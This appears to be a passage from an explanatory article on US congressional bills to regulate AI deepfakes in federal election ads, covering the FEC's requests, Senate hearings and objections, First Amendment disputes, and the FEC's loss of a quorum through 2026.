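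Schiff's later account doesn't resolve this. In 2026, as a senator, he reintroduced the bill with the same provisions and defended it in an op-ed, which his office republished as *In New Sacramento Bee Op-Ed, Sen. Schiff Calls for New Guardrails*. He wrote that two California candidates' AI videos would remain legal because they did not claim to come from their opponents' campaigns "or to reflect actual footage of them". The second reason suggests that realistic footage might break the rule even in an openly sponsored ad, but the bill's text doesn't clearly support that reading. Schiff also cited a Georgia congressman's deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff among ads that "come very close to the line or cross it", but didn't say which it did.

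The NO FAKES Act, H.R. 9551, which another bipartisan group introduced in the House five days before the AI Ads Act, gives the FEC no power over campaign ads. It concerns a person's right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, as Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) explains of the current version. The 2024 bill went to the House Judiciary Committee. Merica's article discusses both acts, which are easy to confuse, and any account that says the NO FAKES Act widens the FEC's authority has probably mistaken it for Schiff's AI Ads Act.

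### The fake confession under three bills

The table shows how one bill of each kind would treat the fake confession video if the sender paid to run it shortly before a federal election.

| Who sends the video | Existing law | AI Transparency in Elections Act | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | AI Ads Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent posing as the victim | Illegal | Needs an AI label as well | Illegal; victim can sue | Illegal, even without a damaging message |
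| A scammer raising money in the victim's name | Illegal | Needs an AI label as well | Illegal; victim can sue | Illegal, as now |
| An outside group trying to hurt the victim | Outside the candidate rule | Legal with an AI label | Illegal; victim can sue | Illegal if the group poses as the victim; probably legal if it openly names itself |
| An opponent who openly names his campaign as sponsor | Disputed | Legal with an AI label | Illegal; victim can sue | Still disputed |

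The label bill works best on the most honest senders. An opponent who runs the video openly might add the notice to avoid a fine, but a scammer who is already breaking the law has little reason to. The notice would also expose a sender who is hiding their identity, because the approved spoken wording names whoever paid.

The ban closes both gaps, since it covers outside groups and treats a convincing fabrication as an offence in itself. The AI Ads Act covers outside groups only when they pose as the victim, and it doesn't make fabrication an offence in itself.

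The label bill covers only people who pay for an ad, so it doesn't apply if someone posts the video for free. The other two bills have no such limit.

### How close were the bills to what the FEC and Weintraub wanted?

The AI Ads Act came closest to the FEC's request. According to Potter, the commission has asked Congress since 2004 to extend the candidate rule to "all persons purporting to act on behalf of candidates" or on behalf of real or fictitious political committees. The FEC also asked Congress to remove the damage requirement, so it asked for more than the summary of the 2015 list suggests. Schiff's bill would have made both changes, and its sponsors said in their press release, *Chavez-DeRemer, Colleagues Introduce Landmark Bipartisan Bill to Combat Fraudulent AI Campaign Ads* (2024), that it would "codify bipartisan recommendations" from the FEC.

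Weintraub's only documented link to the bill is that she helped approve the 2023 list that repeated the request. The release credits the commission but doesn't name her. Merica reports that Public Citizen's lobbyist Craig Holman helped write the text. Fitzpatrick told Merica that the FEC "does not have the teeth, the regulatory authority, to protect the election". This complaint was broader than the commission's, and his bill would not have fully resolved it.

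Potter supported the FEC's request but thought it insufficient, because some of the worst deepfakes may not show a candidate speaking or acting on her own behalf. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have covered many of these deepfakes and went well beyond what the commission had asked for. It would have relied more on candidates' lawsuits than on the FEC.

The two labeling bills fit the view Weintraub expressed in her letter to the FCC that the public would benefit from knowing when an ad used AI. They would also have covered paid online ads, which the FCC's proposal left out. But she was writing about another agency's rule, and neither bill would have specified when a deepfake is fraud.

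Espaillat's bill, H.R. 4611, came closest to the rulemaking Weintraub wanted on disclaimers. She thought the FEC should explain how disclaimers affect whether a deepfake is fraudulent, and the bill would have ordered the agency to define a notice clear enough to make a cloned voice lawful.

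## Why did the bills stall, and what has happened since?

The Senate never held a recorded vote on either of Klobuchar's main bills, the label requirement and the ban. Republicans on the Rules Committee opposed both, and in July 2024 one of them blocked an attempt to pass the bills without a vote. The proposal closest to the FEC's own request, a wider fraudulent misrepresentation provision, never reached that stage. Weintraub has since left the FEC, which has been unable to enforce existing law for more than nineteen months.

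### From the hearing to the Senate floor

The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, which handles election law, held a hearing on AI on September 27, 2023, which Dickerson attended. The transcript, *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023), shows that Klobuchar, the committee's chair, wanted to ban the worst deepfakes, require labels on other AI ads and give the FEC the power it needed. She took no side in the commissioners' dispute over whether existing law already gave the agency that power, saying there was "nothing wrong with spelling it out if that is the barrier".

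Klobuchar hoped to pass legislation by the end of the year. She asked the five witnesses whether AI might deceive voters and whether voters needed guardrails against it, and they all nodded. But Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, and Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, had just argued in their opening statements against the kinds of bill she wanted.

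The committee acted nearly eight months later, on May 15, 2024, when it approved the ban, the label bill and a third bill on voluntary guidelines for election officials, as the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) shows. Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security* gives the votes as 9–2 on each of the first two and 11–0 on the guidelines. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reports that no Republican on the committee supported the ban or the label bill, and that the official count left out absent members who voted no by proxy, including Ted Cruz and the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell. The committee had nine Democrats and eight Republicans at the time of the hearing, so it was probably almost evenly divided on those two bills.

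None of the three bills widened the fraudulent misrepresentation provision. Klobuchar had called for clear FEC authority at the hearing, but the committee never voted on it.

On July 31, fewer than 100 days before the election, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the ban by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a vote but fails if a single senator objects. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024), she calls the bill "overly broad" and warns that its vague terms would chill protected speech. Klobuchar then made the same request for the label bill, and Fischer objected again, though she said she would welcome "a thoughtful policy proposal" on deepfakes. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), Klobuchar still hoped to reach an agreement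 with Fischer in the fall, at least on labels.

As majority leader, Chuck Schumer could have brought the bills to the floor over one senator's objection, and the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that he had urged the Senate that day to pass both "without delay". But opponents could have insisted on 60 votes to end debate, and Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats. Klobuchar had named three Republican supporters of the ban (Josh Hawley, Susan Collins and Pete Ricketts), and Lisa Murkowski cosponsored the label bill. Even if all four had voted for both bills, the sponsors would have been five votes short. Legilist, a legislative database, lists no action on the label bill after it was placed on the Senate calendar, on the day the committee approved it.

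The AI Ads Act, which would have widened the existing provision, reached the House only on September 17. Schiff and Fitzpatrick told Merica that it was unlikely to pass that year, but they expected little opposition and hoped to attach it to a must-pass measure at the end of the session. Schiff called it "probably the lowest hanging fruit there is". No such measure included it, all the bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and their optimism was never tested. Congress never voted on the FEC's modest request, so the defeat of the broader bills is weak evidence of whether Republicans would have accepted it.

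### Could a ban survive the First Amendment?

The opponents' main stated reason was free speech, and Cohn made that argument most carefully at the hearing. Courts apply their strictest test to laws that restrict political speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and restricts speech no more than necessary. Cohn thought a ban on AI deception would struggle to meet each of these requirements.

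He saw no evidence that deepfakes were a unique threat, citing a study in which they were no more credible or emotionally manipulative than other doctored media. He also argued that a law aimed at AI would miss deceptive edits made with ordinary software, which have misled people for longer, and would restrict some speech that the Constitution protects. In his view, the government had less restrictive options, such as teaching digital literacy or leaving candidates to rebut the fakes.

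Senators and other witnesses disputed the evidence. Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, cited a 2020 study in which 85 percent of viewers found deepfakes credible, and Maya Wiley, who led a civil rights coalition, cited RAND research in which roughly a third to a half of participants took a deepfake for real. These figures do not contradict Cohn's study as much as the exchange suggested, because many people can believe deepfakes and believe other doctored footage just as readily. That would justify worrying about fabricated video but give little reason to limit a law to video made with AI.

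Potter, the former FEC chairman, replied that a politician may describe an opponent's position unfairly because he is still speaking for himself. But nobody, Potter argued, has a First Amendment right to invent words and attribute them to an opponent. Klobuchar cited a recent 7–2 Supreme Court decision by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, which said that the First Amendment does not shield fraud.

Cohn replied that fraud normally requires someone to rely on the lie and be harmed by it, and that the bill would in effect presume both. He also pointed to a 2012 Mitt Romney ad that edited Barack Obama's words to make him seem to belittle business owners. Potter would have allowed that ad because Obama did say the words. That distinction is workable, but a voter who saw the edited clip would be about as misled as one who saw a fake.

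Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Cohn on realistic footage of a senator saying things she never said. Cohn conceded that the government could, in principle, regulate some knowing deception of that kind, but he doubted that anyone could draft the law narrowly enough.

The wording did give opponents grounds to object. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the Biden campaign might break the law by using AI software to make the president look younger in photographs, and Chilson said it potentially could. James Czerniawski and Scott Blackburn of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, made similar complaints in a letter to the committee. They suggested in *Testimony* (2024) that the ban might cover a fundraising email with a candidate's wrinkles removed, or an ad with an American flag added behind her.

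The sponsors answered that the ban covered only "materially" deceptive content. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, told the committee that courts were well equipped to apply such a test. The ban would not cover the flag, which would hardly give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression of the candidate. Hagerty's example is harder to judge, because Biden's age was a real issue and the bill did not define "materially". A campaign lawyer might well have advised against using the photograph, which is how Chilson said vague penalties chill speech.

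In *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech*, McConnell (2024) objected to giving politicians "another tool to take down speech they don't like" and to extending the rules to unpaid speech, which he said modern campaign finance law had not regulated in its 50 years. He thought the existing system could handle deepfakes, since campaigns already challenge false ads and broadcasters remove some of them. This is a weak answer to an opponent's deepfake, because federal law bars broadcasters from censoring a candidate's own ads, and Klobuchar had pointed out at the hearing that online platforms did not police ads the way television networks did.

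Witnesses had a different objection to labels. Chilson told the committee that AI already helps cameras focus and software remove blemishes, so a broad rule might require a notice on nearly every ad. Cohn added that voters would then learn to ignore the notices, or to distrust honest and deceptive ads equally. Klobuchar told Cohn she found this persuasive enough to look at again, and she later said the hearing had led her to exempt minor changes in her next label bill.

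Fischer objected anyway, which suggests that better drafting alone would not have won over the committee's Republicans, at least on labels. McConnell had opposed labels on more basic grounds, arguing that disclaimers had always told voters who paid for or endorsed an ad and had never regulated its content. Potter replied that a viewer who needs to know who paid for a message also needs to know whether the person on screen is really speaking.

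Klobuchar believed the label bill stood on "solid Constitutional ground" because the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. She wanted it to help especially with parody, and mentioned a video Elon Musk had just shared in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris mocked her. The video's maker, Christopher Kohls, later sued California over a new state law against deceptive election content, which required a label even on parody. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024, partly because the label would have filled the whole frame of his video. The judge struck the law down in August 2025.

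The ruling gives Klobuchar's opponents some support, but it counts more against requiring labels on satire than against her ban, which exempted satire. In January 2025, however, another federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes while a challenge by Kohls and a state legislator went ahead. She did not decide whether the ban was constitutional.

### Other reasons for the stall

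Fischer's floor objections were also about the federal government's role in elections. She said the ban recycled parts of the For the People Act (H.R. 1), the Democrats' large election bill, and that the label bill echoed the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, two earlier attempts to widen disclosure. These comparisons had some basis. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House had passed the For the People Act in the previous Congress with some provisions on deepfakes. The label bill also changed how the FEC handled complaints, which made it easier to present as part of an older dispute.

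But the history doesn't explain everything, since Hawley and Collins supported the ban and Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, helped lead the House version. Klobuchar answered Fischer by saying that Hawley would never back a radical bill. This was a fair reply to the charge of partisanship, but it did not persuade the committee's Republicans, who did not include Hawley or Collins.

Both sides cited the states in their arguments. Fischer said at the committee vote that campaigns could already go to state courts over fraudulent or defamatory ads, perhaps faster than they could act under the bills. According to Truthdig, she also objected that the bills would override state law and encroach on state control of elections. Czerniawski and Blackburn also wanted to leave regulation largely to the states.

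Klobuchar counted 18 states that had passed laws on AI in elections by July 2024, including Texas, Florida and Mississippi. She took this as evidence that Republicans could support such rules and that Congress was leaving federal elections less protected. She said the state laws covered state political advertising, and she wanted a consistent standard for federal candidates. Her argument on that point was the stronger one, because voters in the other 32 states had no comparable law and a federal candidate's online ad can reach all of them.

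The election calendar better explains why the House bill stalled than why the Senate bills did. Schiff and his cosponsors introduced the House bill seven weeks before the election and openly counted on attaching it to a larger bill. Klobuchar's ban had been before the Senate for a year by then. The short calendar made floor time scarce and unanimous consent attractive, but the Senate bills had already met opposition in May. Merica also reports a broader reluctance in Congress to stifle the AI industry. That reluctance seems unlikely to have been decisive, because OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce had endorsed Klobuchar's ban.

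Analysts' doubts about the FEC's ability to act were sound reasons to design a law carefully, but there is little sign that they persuaded anyone to oppose one. In September 2024 the Congressional Research Service warned that if Congress told the FEC to write rules without detailed guidance, the commission might not find four votes for any of them. Potter, who favored new legislation, had told the Rules Committee that FEC enforcement was "often gridlocked and slow".

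Opponents tended to worry that the agency would do too much. Czerniawski and Blackburn predicted that the ban would turn the FEC into a "ministry of political truth", with its general counsel's office deciding what was deceptive. They overstated the agency's role, since the ban relied mainly on lawsuits by candidates. They had a stronger case against the label bill, which would have let complainants sue the FEC for inaction much sooner. They wrote that the agency was already fighting eight lawsuits over delay and would have to put AI complaints ahead of more important cases.

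### An agency without a quorum

When President Trump dismissed Weintraub in February 2025, she said publicly that there was a legal way to replace commissioners and that he had not followed it. She meant that a president can nominate a successor for the Senate to confirm. FECA has no provision on whether a president may fire a commissioner.

Her removal and the resignations of Cooksey and Dickerson left the FEC with only three members from May 2025, one short of the number it needs to act. Trainor left about five months later for an unsuccessful run for Congress in Texas. The only remaining members were Broussard and Lindenbaum, the two Democrats who had helped write the 2024 compromise on AI and urged Congress to do more.

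The commission was still in this state when the 2026 midterms arrived. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that it had two members during what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record. Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026), drawing on CBS, reported that the commission could not open investigations, issue fines, write rules or give candidates formal legal guidance. Its staff could still process and publish campaign finance reports and flag missing data.

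The argument over what the candidate rule covers had therefore lost most of its immediate importance. The FEC had promised in 2024 to apply the rule to AI case by case, but now it could not pursue even a campaign that plainly posed as its opponent. In 2023, Ossoff had questioned Cohn about fabricated footage of senators, which was then a hypothetical. He later became the subject of the Georgia congressman's deepfake that Schiff cited in 2026.

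Sponsors had not given up on Congress. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in March 2025, and Schiff brought back the AI Ads Act in 2026.

Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, but the Senate did little about them until after the midterms. The Rules Committee approved both on party lines on December 1, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the full Senate was due to vote on December 7 on a package of more than 100 nominees that included them. Republicans had reason to hurry because Democrats had won control of the Senate for the following year.

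Confirmation would give the commission four members, two from each party, so a single dissent would block a rule or an investigation. The members would also take on a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, with a staff reduced by retirements and resignations.
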